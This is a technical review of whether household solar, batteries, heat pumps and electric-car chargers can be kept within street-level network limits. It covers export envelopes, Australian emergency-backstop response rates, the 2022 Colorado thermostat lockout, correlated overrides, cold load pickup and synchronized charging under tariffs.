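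Simulations of 52 low-voltage networks in Queensland compared how much energy customers would lose under different kinds of limits. With today's solar, a seasonal timetable of limits discarded 3.9% of the energy, while model-free envelopes discarded 1.1% with equal limits and 0.2% with optimised ones. With solar on every home, the timetable discarded 5.1%, and the model-free envelopes discarded 6.6% with equal limits and 1.9% with optimised ones. The timetable's figures are too low because it did not account for voltage. The simulations measured lost energy, not how often the limits failed, so they support the economic case for model-free envelopes more than the safety case.

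A model-free envelope is a prediction with an error rate, so a proof that relies on it would need a bound on that error for patterns of use that have not yet occurred. Past readings can't provide that bound without further assumptions about the circuit.

### Envelopes in use

South Australia has gone furthest in using envelopes. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report* (2023) covers a trial from September 2021 to June 2023 with AusNet Services, a network company in Victoria. South Australian customers previously had a fixed export limit of 5 kW per phase wherever they lived, but the scheme now lets them export up to 10 kW per phase when the network has room. Since 2023, every new solar inverter in the state must be able to receive envelopes, and SA Power Networks' *Powering ahead* (2025) says the option is now open to new and upgrading solar customers across the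 state.

Energex and its sister company Ergon offer similar connections in Queensland. In Victoria, Powercor's *Flexible exports is coming* (2026) announced that, from 1 July 2026, customers who would otherwise have a limit of zero could choose an envelope of up to 10 kW. In Powercor's trial, customers could export freely more than 90% of the time. If that figure includes nights, exports could still be restricted for almost 900 hours a year, and these would tend to be the sunny hours when households have the most power to sell.

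Import limits are less developed than export limits. Wickramasinghe and colleagues report that Australian companies had not defined a cap on imports, although Project EDGE used 14 kW, based on a 60-amp fuse. The envelopes in use therefore do little to protect the feeder when many cars on a street charge at once on a winter evening.

Geth adds that most schemes have focused on limits in the medium-voltage network, and very few explicitly model the low-voltage network. He also warns that errors in the network data may bias the limits. ARENA's *Project Converge ACT Distributed Energy Resources Demonstration Pilot* (2024), on a trial in the Australian Capital Territory, recommends improving both real-time data and standing records as the use of envelopes spreads. A company that doesn't model its low-voltage network can't prove that the limits it sends to households are safe, though they may well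 be safer than fixed limits.

The default limit may be too high for some feeders. Geth says that companies aim to guarantee every customer 1.5 kW of export at all times, and an inverter that loses contact typically falls back to about the same figure. The street with ten homes on one phase would then export 15 kW, well below the 40.5 kW it can take. But on the feeder that Nimalsiri and colleagues simulated, equal limits could be no higher than about 1.07 kW. If a server failed under those conditions and all 90 inverters went to 1.5 kW, they would export up to 135 kW, and the feeder would apparently break a limit. According to SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports*, a few places can't support the default, and the minimum is set at zero for a very small number of properties. A proof of safety would require the company to make this calculation for every feeder, assuming that all the homes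 are offline at once.

A guarantee would also need evidence that inverters follow their limits. SA Power Networks' *Consumer Energy Resource Compliance for Small-Embedded Generation 2026* reports that the share of compliant sites has risen from about 40% to 90% since 2022. That figure reflects whether installers completed the paperwork, registered the system and tested that it could respond. An inverter can pass at installation and later lose its internet connection or settings. Few public figures show how often homes exceed their envelopes, or how often voltages go outside their limits while every home complies.

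A single home that exceeds its limit can make the voltage unsafe. If nine homes on the single-phase street keep to their 4 kW limits and the tenth exports 10 kW, the total is 46 kW and the voltage reaches about 254 V. To keep the street safe despite one such home, the company would have to cut the other nine homes' limits to about 3.4 kW each.

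## Do household devices and their owners follow instructions?

A limit or a command protects the network only if a device in the home acts on it. An aggregator's command usually passes through a manufacturer's server and the household's internet connection, and the owner may want to use the device differently. Australian tests of remote solar control suggest that a third to a half of the sites that should respond may fail to, mostly because of faulty installation, servers and internet links. Programmes that adjust air conditioning or car charging have these failures too, and their customers can usually refuse an adjustment.

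### From the command to the meter

Suppose an aggregator wants electric cars to send power back to the grid at 6 pm. It can lose part of the response at each step:

1. **Registration.** The aggregator's list has to include the charger and link it to the right meter.
2. **Delivery.** The command has to reach the charger, which may be offline.
3. **Presence.** The car has to be at home and plugged in.
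4. **Energy.** The car needs more charge than its owner has reserved for driving. Similarly, a water heater with a full tank of hot water has no consumption to postpone.
5. **Consent.** The owner can opt out before the event or override it while it runs.
6. **Measurement.** Someone has to work out from the meter how much the home changed its use.
7. **Retention.** The owner has to stay in the programme until the next event.

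In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 correctly registered cars, 60% are plugged in, 90% of those have chargers that are online, 70% of those have charge to spare, and 90% of those cars' owners let the event run. This leaves 340 cars that respond. Overrides account for only 38 of the 660 that don't, so a low override rate is a poor guide to how much power a fleet will deliver.

Programme reports often count commands instead of responses. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) records 64 events in a pilot with 150 home-battery customers, but gives no override rate. The American utility had installed about 4,700 remote switches in nine months, mostly to replace worn-out ones from before 2005. Its water-heater programme was short of control modules and had deployed only one unit.

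### What happened when Australia turned solar down

On mild, sunny days, rooftop solar can leave too little demand on the Australian grid for the market operator, AEMO, to run it securely. Several states therefore require new solar systems to have an emergency backstop, which lets the network company or retailer reduce their output remotely when other options have run out. AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) compares the schemes.

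| Scheme | Sites set up correctly | Response when called |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, older scheme | Unknown; no test at installation | 30–40% of all sites in November 2022, 49% in August 2024 |
| South Australia, flexible exports | 83% | 70–75% of correctly set-up sites; another 10–15% fell back to a low limit |
| Western Australia | 75–82% | 70–75% of correctly set-up sites |
| Victoria | 70–80% | No full-scale activation by June 2025 |
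| Queensland | 71% had the signalling device; 26% of those passed their first inspection, 59% after repairs | No full-scale activation by June 2025 |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row gives the overall response rate. If 70–80% of sites are set up correctly and 70–85% of those respond, only about 50–68% of the sites that should have a working backstop respond.

South Australia used the flexible-exports scheme in a real emergency on 15 February 2024. The eligible sites were generating 11.1 MW, and the command and its fallback settings removed 4.9 MW, or 44%. The rest shows where a command can fail:

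| What happened to the 11.1 MW | MW |
|---|---|
| Sites cut their exports to almost nothing | 4.1 |
| Sites lost contact and fell back to 1.5 kW | 0.8 |
| Homes used the power themselves, as the scheme allows | 2.2 |
| Sites had never passed the installation test | 2.0 |
| Sites exceeded a fixed export limit | 1.0 |
| Sites had passed the test but did not respond | 0.8 |
| Sites exported within a fixed limit | 0.1 |

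(The rows add up to 11.0 because of rounding.) Installation has improved since then. The share of sites with fixed limits that obeyed them rose from 40% in February 2024 to 97% by June 2025, after SA Power Networks made compliance a condition for installers to keep connecting systems.

Failures after a successful installation are harder to prevent. The companies that run the schemes suspect that overloaded servers, changes of internet provider, altered settings and software updates cause them. In the older South Australian scheme, some technology providers achieved response rates of 80–90% and others 10–30%, and each provider's rate stayed about the same from one event to the next. A server that can reach one inverter may fail when it has to reach thousands at once, so AEMO wants regular tests at full scale.

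Some devices respond too late. In past activations, equipment from four manufacturers took one to three hours to respond, and some devices took six hours. AEMO would like a response within about 15 minutes, because it has to return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes, but it accepts 60 minutes as a practical first target. An inverter that reduces its output after three hours misses even that target, although a daily log might record it as compliant.

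New South Wales will check each new system with a short internet test on site, according to the NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* (2026). South Australia holds an annual drill to find sites that stop responding after installation. PV Tech's *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia* describes plans to turn down solar at about 100,000 homes for less than an hour on 25 August. AEMO recommends that tests of internet-based schemes last at least 60 to 90 minutes, because a shorter test can't show whether a device is slow or not responding at all. Parkinson's *Like a fire drill for the grid* (2026) describes remote shut-off as a blunt instrument that is necessary because rooftop solar dominates daytime supply.

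The command to start again can also fail. About 28,000 sites turned down in the 2024 drill, and 26 of them, all in the older scheme, took more than a month to resume exporting.

When remote commands fall short, a network company can raise the voltage so that inverters cut their output. This method needs no internet connection to the home. It provided 40 MW of the 71 MW reduction in South Australia in March 2021, compared with 14 MW from the household scheme. But it could violate the sample specification for a street, which limits the voltage to 253 V even during an emergency on the wider grid. A proof for the street would need a rule for which requirement takes priority.

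### How often do people override?

Override rates are easy to misread because they can be counted in several ways. If 1,000 homes each face ten events and 100 of them override once, the override rate is 10% per home but 1% per home per event. Both rates count an override ten minutes before the end of an event the same as one ten minutes after the start, although the later override loses far less of the planned change in energy use. Some counts may also exclude people who opt out before the event.

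*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with households in three programmes, one fully automated, one that worked through an app and one manual. The automated households cut their consumption five times as much as those that had to act themselves. Smart equipment made no difference if the household still had to act. With full automation, nobody has to remember to start an event, and it continues unless somebody stops it.

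In a randomised trial, Blonz et al. (2025) encouraged households to switch on a thermostat feature that reduces air conditioning during the most expensive afternoon hours. The feature made homes warmer than households preferred, mainly where people were usually home during the day, but they rarely overrode it. The trial shows that people will repeatedly accept a small discomfort in return for a lower bill. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a long emergency event in a heatwave, when rooms get hotter and households may have no choice about the timing.

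More homes drop out of longer events, even if the hourly override rate stays the same. If 5% of the remaining homes override each hour, 5% will have dropped out after one hour and 19% after four. In a real event the hourly rate would probably rise, because the rooms keep getting warmer. On a very hot day, the homes that override may also be the ones whose air conditioners would have used the most power, in which case the programme loses a larger share of its demand reduction than of its homes.

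The average demand-response event in American programmes fell from nearly three hours in 2021 to under two and a half in 2024, according to figures in Utility Dive that appear to come from a vendor. The article credits better targeting and forecasts that allow for some overrides. It also reports that 13% of American households take part in a demand-response programme and that many participants still drop out.

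People can also leave for reasons unrelated to discomfort. When Xcel Energy introduced a new tariff for vehicle charging in August 2022, 15 customers switched to it from the company's peak-pricing programme for vehicles.

Thermostat results are a poor guide to other devices. People notice a warm room within about an hour, but they may never notice that a water heater did not run until midnight. Home battery owners have little reason to object to a discharge until a storm threatens a power cut, when many may want to keep their charge at once. Drivers who find their electric car only half charged in the morning have a strong reason to refuse the next event. The set H of household behaviour in a safety specification therefore needs separate assumptions for each type of device.

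### The Colorado lockout

On 30 August 2022, Xcel prevented about 22,000 households in Colorado from changing their own thermostats for several hours. The households belonged to AC Rewards, a voluntary programme that paid $100 for joining and $25 a year. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers couldn't override Xcel's control of their thermostats. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

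When it was above 90°F (32°C) outside, one customer, Tony Talarico, found a thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Talarico said he hadn't known Xcel could lock the thermostat and that he took an emergency to mean a danger to life, such as a large wildfire. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, replied that customers had chosen to join for the payments and had agreed to give up some control. The terms did allow the lock, and the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) explains that customers could override ordinary events but not declared emergencies.

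KNSI's *22000 colorado xcel energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) reports that about 45,600 customers were enrolled, so the lockout affected fewer than half of them. The station also found customers who felt foolish for having signed up. It is unclear whether many customers left the program afterward. Xcel's update that November reports more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year, but most of that period came before the lockout. The update doesn't mention the lockout or report how many participants left.

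### Should households keep the right to override?

The case for a right to override is strongest where a mistake could hurt someone. The household knows when a baby or a sick relative is at home, and the utility generally doesn't. An override also protects people against faulty software and wrong records, because the person in the room can see that something has gone wrong, and it makes joining less risky. Three years before the lockout, South Dakota's regulator asked why customers who could opt out should get a rebate. Xcel Energy replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that the programme offers customers a flexible way to take part, and that it tracks opt-outs and may change the terms for customers who abuse the option.

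However, people most want to override on the hottest days, when the grid also most needs the reduction. If enough of them do, the operator may have to cut off whole districts, leaving everyone there without air conditioning, including people who never joined and were never paid. A utility that pays for capacity can reasonably expect it to be available in the emergency it was bought for.

The benefit of a lockout depends on how many people would leave the programme if they could not override. Suppose 15% of participants would normally override. A lockout raises the response from 85% of homes to 100%, but if more than 15% then quit, fewer homes will respond to the next event than before the lockout, even if overrides are blocked again. Nobody seems to have published the departure figures needed to settle this for Colorado.

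A less drastic programme can withhold the payment for an event from anyone who overrides it, or lock thermostats only up to a stated indoor temperature and exempt homes with medical needs. Solar customers need less protection, because a home that stops exporting loses some income but stays as cool. AEMO heard of no strong customer concerns in the regions where the solar backstop is well established.

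### Ten thousand homes

Aggregators often argue that individual refusals average out over a large fleet. Whether they do depends on why people refuse. The following is arithmetic with assumed values. If n homes each override with probability p, and every pair of decisions has correlation ρ, the variance of the number of overrides is

**n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ].**

For 10,000 homes and p = 0.15, the expected number of overrides is 1,500. If the homes decide independently (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is the square root of 1,275, or about 36 homes, and the aggregator can count on about 8,500 homes responding. With a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is about 500 times as large and the standard deviation is about 800 homes. In percentage terms, the fleet is then about as predictable as 20 independent homes.

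Even a correlation of 0.05 between homes can be a serious problem. It could mean, for example, that 12.3% of homes override on nine event days in ten and 39% do so on the tenth, perhaps because of a heatwave. The average is still 15%, but in a fleet of 10,000 homes, 3,900 drop out on the tenth day. Adding more homes doesn't help, because the new homes are in the same heatwave. The standard deviation of the share that overrides stays at about 8 percentage points whether the fleet has ten thousand homes or a million.

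Device failures can be correlated much more strongly than people's choices. If a third of the fleet depends on one manufacturer's server and that server goes down, all of those devices fail together. A forecast based on the average failure rate per device would give this a probability of practically zero.

### Measuring a response against a baseline

A home's demand response is the difference between its metered use during an event and what it would have used without the event. Programmes cannot observe the second quantity, so they use an estimate called a baseline. A common method averages the home's use at the same hours on recent days without events, then adjusts for how the event day differs.

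Suppose a home averaged 2.0 kW in the early evening over the past ten days. The event day is hotter, and the home would have used 2.8 kW without the event. The thermostat reduces this to 2.1 kW, a real saving of 0.7 kW, but compared with the ten-day baseline, use appears to have risen by 0.1 kW. If the home used 40% more than usual that morning, scaling up the baseline by 40% gives 2.8 kW and the correct saving. But if the programme cooled the house in advance and pushed the morning's use to 60% above normal, the scaled baseline becomes 3.2 kW and the saving appears to be 1.1 kW.

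For a single home, these baseline errors can be larger than the response. Averaging across homes reduces only the independent part of the errors, as with overrides. If each home's baseline has a standard error of 1 kW, the error in the average of 10,000 homes is 0.01 kW when the errors are independent. When their correlation is 0.05, it is about 0.22 kW, almost a third of the 0.7 kW saving. A verifier may therefore be unable to tell a fleet that delivered what it promised from one that delivered much less.

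A better comparison uses homes without an event at the time. Bailey and colleagues randomised the timing of events separately for each household, so the households without an event at any moment showed what the others would probably have used. This gives a sound estimate of the average response, but it doesn't show whether a particular home complied. To use this method in an emergency, a utility would have to leave some homes out of the event.

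An export limit is easier to verify, because anyone can compare the meter reading with the limit, but it is harder to find out why the export was low. In the 2024 drill, AEMO counted an older-scheme site as responding if its export fell below 0.48 kW per phase within 50 minutes. The 30–40% response rate from the emergencies of November 2022 is probably an overestimate, because some sites may have exported little anyway and the network company had also raised the voltage to make inverters cut back.

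### Guarantees fitted to past behaviour

With enough past events, an aggregator can promise a response and limit the chance of falling short, without modelling why households do or don't respond. Suppose it has records of m events and promises no more than the worst response among them. If conditions stay the same, so that each of the m + 1 events, including the next one, is equally likely to be the worst, the next event has at most a 1/(m + 1) chance of falling short.

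That chance is about 1.5% with 64 events, the number in Xcel's battery pilot. Reaching the 0.1% in the sample specification would take 999 events. A programme that calls 15 events a summer would need 67 summers, and the owners, the devices and probably the climate would change over that time.

The assumption that conditions stay the same is also least likely to hold when the promise matters most. Utilities call emergency events on unusually bad days, but most of their records come from ordinary days. New customers may be less enthusiastic than the first to join. A different payment or a longer event changes people's choices, and a firmware update can change thousands of devices overnight. In Colorado, six years of records came from events that customers could override, so the records contained no evidence of how people would react if they couldn't.

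A street-level guarantee is safer if it depends on as few responses as possible. In the earlier example, ten homes on one phase each export 5 kW, but the voltage limit allows only 40.5 kW in total. If the network company orders all ten to stop exporting, at least two must do so to meet the limit. AEMO's typical figures are that 80% of sites are set up correctly and 75% of those respond, so each home stops with probability 0.6. If the homes fail independently, the chance that fewer than two stop is about 0.17%, already above the permitted 0.1%.

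If all ten inverters also depend on one server that is down 2% of the time, the chance of failure rises to about 2.2%. The 1.5 kW fallback limit removes most of this extra risk, because the street can easily carry that much from each of the ten homes at once. But the fallback works only if an inverter detects the loss of contact and has the right setting, and both depend on the same installation process that left a fifth of the sites in the example unable to receive commands.

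## What happens when many devices switch at the same time?

A network operator gets too little response when commands fail, but a command that works everywhere at once can also do harm. Network companies size transformers and cables on the assumption that homes will not all draw their peak power at the same time.

### Load diversity

The diversity factor measures how much homes' peaks are spread out over time. It is the sum of the homes' individual peaks divided by the peak of their combined load. If 66 homes each peak at 8 kW but together never exceed 181 kW, the factor is 528/181, or 2.9. The company can then install a transformer about a third of the size it would need if every home peaked at once.

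Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, use a sizing rule that Boiteux and Stasi proposed in 1964:

**q_T = Σ (q̄ᵢ + λKᵢσᵢ)**

Here q̄ᵢ is home i's average load in the peak period, σᵢ is the standard deviation of that load, λ is a safety margin, and Kᵢ is the correlation between the home's load and the whole street's. Suppose each of the 66 homes has an average load of 2 kW with a standard deviation of 2 kW, and λ is 3. If the homes act independently, K is 0.12 and the transformer needs a capacity of 181 kW. A correlation of 0.2 between each pair of homes raises K to 0.46 and the required capacity to 314 kW. If all the homes' loads rise and fall together, K is 1 and the required capacity is 528 kW, even though no home uses more energy.

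### Cold load pickup

Electric heaters in different houses normally switch on and off at different times, even though nobody coordinates them. A thermostat might switch a heat pump on when the room falls to 19.9°C and off when it reaches 20.1°C. If a 5 kW heat pump has to run 40% of the time to replace the heat the house loses, it might run for 16 minutes and then stay off for 24. Houses differ in insulation, and people open doors and change settings, so the cycles in different houses don't stay synchronized.

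In 100 such homes, about 40 heat pumps are running at any moment, and together they draw 200 kW, with a standard deviation of about 25 kW. The chance that all 100 run at once by coincidence is 0.4¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁰.

Power cuts cause this kind of simultaneous switching. If the cut is long enough, every room cools below its lower limit, and every thermostat turns the heating on when power returns. In the example, the load is then 500 kW instead of 200 kW. Engineers call this cold load pickup. According to *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020), it can follow outages as short as ten minutes. In the example, a ten-minute outage brings 25 of the 60 idle homes down to their lower limit, so the load returns at about 325 kW.

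How long the high load lasts depends on how cold the houses get. *Stochastic Crew Placement for Winter Storm Restoration of Rural Distribution Feeders* (2026) describes the cooling with a standard equation,

**θ(h) = θ_a + (θ⁰ − θ_a)·e^(−h/τ),**

where θ⁰ is the starting temperature, θ_a the outdoor temperature, h the hours without power and τ a time constant that is larger for better-insulated houses. With 20°C indoors, 0°C outdoors and a τ of 40 hours, a four-hour outage cools the house to 18.1°C. Each home has missed 8 kWh of electricity for heating, and its heat pump has 3 kW to spare above normal use, so it needs about 2.5 hours at full power to catch up. This assumes constant output. Real heat pumps deliver less heat in colder weather, and some switch on an electric backup heater, which adds to the peak.

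The usual model of the whole event is a delayed exponential:

- **from t₁ to t₂, the load is S_U;**
- **after t₂, it is S_D + (S_U − S_D)·e^(−α(t − t₂)).**

Power returns at t₁. S_U is the undiversified load, 500 kW in the example, and S_D is the normal diversified load, 200 kW. At t₂ the homes begin to reach their set temperatures and fall out of step again, at a rate set by α. If α is 1 per hour, the load is 310 kW one hour after t₂ and 215 kW after three hours. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) adds an initial phase of a few seconds when motors and transformers draw high inrush currents, and notes that the standard curves leave out uncertainty.

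Planning software often replaces the curve with steps. *Optimizing Service Restoration in Distribution Systems with Uncertain Repair Time and Demand* (2018) uses two blocks, and *DERs-Aided Blackstart and Load Restoration Framework for Distribution Systems* (2024) uses a staircase. A proof could use either, as long as the steps never drop below the curve.

The parameters are harder to obtain than the formula. *Optimal Distribution System Restoration via Tractable Modeling of Decision-Dependent Interruption Cost* (2024) explains that no model of how the pickup depends on outage length is simple enough for optimisation, so researchers collect load data for every length from simulations or past records. Electric heating after outages has been studied since at least 1982, the date of a paper cited in *A Data-Driven Framework for Assessing Cold Load Pick-up Demand in Service Restoration* (2018).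 But few feeders have had enough long winter outages to fit a curve for each length, and records from before heat pumps arrived cover different appliances.

### Restoring power in stages

Consider a feeder that supplies ten blocks of 100 such homes and can carry 3,000 kW. The heat pumps normally draw 2,000 kW, but after a four-hour outage they would draw 5,000 kW. The operator can reconnect six blocks at first. After 2.5 hours these homes are warm and draw 1,200 kW, which makes room for three more blocks. Those homes have been without power for 6.5 hours and need 3.8 hours to warm up. The last block therefore gets power more than ten hours after the outage began, when its homes are at about 15.5°C. (The example leaves out other loads and the gradual decay after t₂.)

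The crew-placement paper uses its cooling equation to calculate a deadline, the time at which a house reaches a minimum temperature. For a minimum of 16°C, the deadline here is 8.9 hours, so the last block misses it.

With control of individual devices, the operator could run each heat pump at an average of 60% of full power and reconnect all ten blocks at once within the 3,000 kW limit. Every home would take about seven hours to get back to 20°C, but none would fall below 18.1°C. The devices would need to store the instruction to run at reduced power in advance, because internet connections may not return at the same time as the power.

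### Cheap hours

Tariffs can make devices switch at the same time every night, because many car chargers and batteries have a timer and customers on the same tariff set it to the same minute. Bailey and colleagues tested this in Alberta with 202 electric cars. They paid one group 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging between 10 pm and 6 am or between 10 am and 2 pm. A second group received the same payment for all home charging but let software choose the times. A control group had neither the payment nor the software.

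Few neighbours there own electric cars, so the researchers assigned the cars to imaginary transformers, ten cars to each, with capacities of 12 to 24 kW. The tariff moved charging out of the evening as intended, but overloads more than doubled. The change in charging times is real, but the number of overloads exaggerates the danger because the researchers deliberately set tight capacities and real transformers can carry up to twice their rating for short periods.

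Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviews this trial and 43 other studies of cars that respond to prices. A companion paper, *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), covers 19 studies of home batteries. Most are simulations. These are the trials and metered cases:

| Place and data | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta, 202 cars | Reward for off-peak charging | Overloads of imaginary transformers more than doubled |
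| Great Britain, 708 home-battery installations | Lowest price from 2 to 5 am | Imports peaked at 2 am, about 40% above the old evening peak |
| Netherlands, 600 homes with chargers | Charge for drawing over 5 kW from 5 pm to 2 am | Charging moved to after 2 am; on groups of ten homes, new overloads outweighed the relief |
| Denmark, metered local loads | Hourly market price and a cheap night rate | 76% of overloads fell at night; load reached 50% above a transformer's rating |
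| Flanders, 42,089 smart meters | Night tariff | Sampled feeders with high-power car charging peaked between 10 pm and 1 am in winter |
| Utrecht, public chargers on five networks | Market price plus a network charge that rises with transformer load | Congestion fell from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time |

*Driving and charging an EV in Australia* (2022), however, found only a small midnight peak. Charging was highest around noon, at an average of 368 watts per car on weekdays, probably because owners charged at work or from their own solar panels. But an average over a whole data set may not show ten cars starting to charge together on one street.

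Drivers also spread out demand somewhat by not charging every day. In a simulation of a Danish city network by Unterluggauer and colleagues, which Hirth summarises, a shared midnight start raised the peak by less than 32%, about as much as uncontrolled charging did. When every car charged on the same day, the peak rose by 183% to 215%, and between 108 and 178 of the 284 transformers were overloaded. Prices can lead drivers to charge on the same days as well as at the same hours. In a Norwegian model by Brockmann and colleagues, drivers who watched prices chose the cheapest nights to plug in. The share of 100 cars charging at once rose from 20% under a flat price to 54% for the most price-sensitive drivers.

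### Does the market price correct itself?

If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, demand rises and that hour should stop being the cheapest. Hirth found that 34 of 38 simulations of car charging left out this effect and used fixed prices. His own model covers 100 German homes on one transformer, half of them with a car that charges according to the hourly price. It assumes that the country has 190,000 identical groups of homes and that the price rises with the cube of the demand that wind and solar don't meet.

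With fixed prices, the street's peak rises from 143 kW to about 610 kW, a 260% increase after allowing for the 18% more electricity that the homes use. With the price feedback, it rises to about 177 kW, a 5% increase after the same allowance. In a similar comparison for home batteries, which half the homes own, the peak rises by 83% with fixed prices and falls by 6% with feedback.

This is a good reason to distrust planning studies that predict a tripling of the peak everywhere. It is a much weaker safety guarantee for a particular street, because the market price responds to the national total. If the street has as many cars as before but the country has a quarter as many, the increase is 78% instead of 5%. The model also requires electricity retailers to predict their customers' response correctly, and Hirth reports anecdotal evidence that they don't.

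The battery paper identifies another weakness. When several hours cost the same, nothing makes identical batteries spread their charging evenly across those hours. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, they all charge then. Retailers then expect high demand in that hour and bid its price up, so the batteries switch to another hour. Hirth computes the balanced outcome directly and assumes that households follow it.

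### Event endings, shared optimisers and software updates

Demand surges at the end of a demand-response event, as it does after an outage. If an aggregator switches off the 100 heat pumps for half an hour, demand falls by 200 kW. When it releases them, they draw 500 kW for about 20 minutes. In another study that Hirth reviews, Shrestha and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated electric cars in Maryland. Pausing charging from 5 to 9 pm cut feeder peaks by up to 12%, but with many cars enrolled, a second peak formed when the pause ended.

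A company that controls a fleet directly can keep devices from switching back and forth between equally cheap hours, because it decides when each battery charges. But an optimiser with no information about individual streets may still overload the network in one of them, and an error in its forecast affects every device in the fleet at once.

A manufacturer can accidentally make many devices switch at the same time. If 100,000 home batteries restarted after a software update and all began charging at 10 kW, they would add 1 GW of load, as much as a large power station produces. That is one in five of the batteries installed under Australia's subsidy. There seem to be no published measurements of such an event, so its likelihood is hard to judge.

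### Random delays

If each of those batteries waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the load rises by about 100 MW a minute instead of by 1 GW at once. Power stations and large batteries then have time to adjust. The rise is nearly steady, because with 100,000 devices the number that start in any one minute varies by only about 1%.

The random delay does little to reduce a street's peak demand. According to Hirth, a car on an 11 kW charger replaces a typical day's driving in less than an hour. If 20 cars each need an hour and start at random in the ten minutes after midnight, all 20 are charging from 12:10 to 1:00 and draw 220 kW, the same peak as without the delay.

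In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home and workplace chargers to wait by default for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and a company must be able to change the maximum remotely. Default charging hours must avoid 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays.

The official legislation website has only the original text of those rules, but a consultation draft, the UK government's *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026), would replace them. It would keep the ten-minute default and the 30-minute capability, and extend both to home batteries and many kinds of electric heating from 31 December 2027. The delay would apply whenever a device starts or changes its power, and the user could cancel it each time. In its *SSES ESA Consultation Response Covering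 Letter*, the manufacturers' trade body BEAMA asks the government to exclude heating, arguing that appliances that are always on would constantly face delays and homes could become less comfortable.

Neither version covers devices that a company is controlling directly. myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained* confirms that chargers providing demand response are exempt today, and the draft keeps an exemption. An exemption makes sense because grid operators sometimes need an immediate response. But a single command can switch these devices together, so the company sending it has to stagger them itself. Delays also have to be independent. If an update leaves every device with the same starting value for its random numbers, they will all wait the same length of time.

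### Staggered tariffs, ramp limits and coordinated charging

A street's charging needs to be spread over several hours, and one way to do this is to give neighbours different cheap periods. Wu and colleagues simulated this for 2,059 customers behind 56 transformers in South Australia, according to Hirth. With an electric car in every home and one off-peak period from 1 am, 34 transformers were overloaded, compared with 5 under a flat price. Staggered start times avoided the overloads. However, the start times have to differ within each street. In a Swedish simulation, each substation had its own prices, which lowered the district's peak but not the peaks of individual substations, because all the cars behind one substation still followed the same price.

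Random start times over a longer period also help. In simulations of ten American feeders by Jones and colleagues, charging as soon as the cheap period began raised the residential peak by 20%, while random starts lowered it by 5%. But random starts don't guarantee a limit on how many cars charge at once. If the 20 one-hour charging sessions start at random over five hours, an average of four cars are charging in the middle of the night, but there is still about a 1% chance at any given moment that nine or more are.

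A ramp limit makes each device raise its power gradually. If every battery in the 1 GW fleet takes ten minutes to reach full power, the total rises at 100 MW a minute, even without random delays. The final load is unchanged, so a ramp limit is no better for a street than a short random delay. None of the studies in Hirth's reviews appears to test a ramp limit.

Coordinated charging deals with the street's limit directly. In the Alberta trial, software charged the ten cars on a shared transformer in sequence. Overloads fell by about half, and drivers who used the system opted out of fewer than 1% of the adjustments. However, 20 of the 70 cars in this group left the trial, compared with 9 of 70 in the tariff group and 3 of 62 in the control group. Bailey and colleagues attribute some of the departures to software trouble, mainly with Teslas, but can't rule out dissatisfaction. The software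 also allowed an overload when it could not otherwise charge every car by its deadline, so it did not guarantee that transformers would stay within their limits.

### Simultaneous action in a safety specification

Past demand data can't show how large an aligned peak will be. Several ordinary winters of readings from the 100 heat-pump homes would give an average of 200 kW and a standard deviation of 25 kW. A statistical model fitted to these readings would place 500 kW twelve standard deviations above the average and give it a probability of almost zero. But demand would reach 500 kW after the first long outage, when the heat pumps all run together as power returns. The model would also underestimate peaks caused by a new shared controller, because the readings were taken before anyone could switch the devices together.

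The set H of household behaviour in the sample specification would therefore have to include a list of common causes, such as each controller, tariff and manufacturer's server, and the return of power after an outage. For a cause c that can switch on a set of devices D_c behind one transformer, the proof would need

**L + Σ Pᵢ ≤ S, summed over every device i in D_c,**

where L is a high estimate of the remaining load, Pᵢ is the full power of device i and S is the transformer's rating. The 66 homes at the start of this section have an L of 181 kW. With a 300 kW transformer and 20 cars at 11 kW, the sum is 401 kW, so the condition fails. It holds if the controller never charges more than ten cars at once, which gives 291 kW.

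If two companies control ten cars each, each company passes the test alone at 291 kW, but the total is 401 kW if both respond to the same cheap hour. The limit therefore has to cover all the controllers on a street together, and somebody has to divide it among them. The specification would also need a rule for restarting after an outage, when every device belongs to D_c, and a cap on how fast a whole fleet may change its power. These duties might fit into the licence that the UK government proposes for companies that control household devices, since its conditions are meant to protect the electricity system as well as consumers.

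## Why does rooftop solar disconnect when a transmission line fails?

A short circuit on a transmission line can lower the voltage across a whole state for a tenth or two of a second. Rooftop inverters are supposed to switch off when their street is cut off from the grid, and some respond to the voltage dip by switching off as if this had happened. On a sunny afternoon, the grid can lose a power station and a tenth or more of its rooftop solar within the same second.

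A proof for one street does not cover transmission faults if it takes the voltage at the top of the feeder as given. A transmission fault changes that voltage for thousands of streets at once, and their combined response then affects the grid that supplies them.

### How a distant fault reaches a house

Suppose a strong source supplies a city substation through an impedance Z_s, and a further impedance Z_f lies between the substation and the fault. While the fault lasts, the voltage at the substation is about

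**V = Z_f / (Z_s + Z_f) per unit.**

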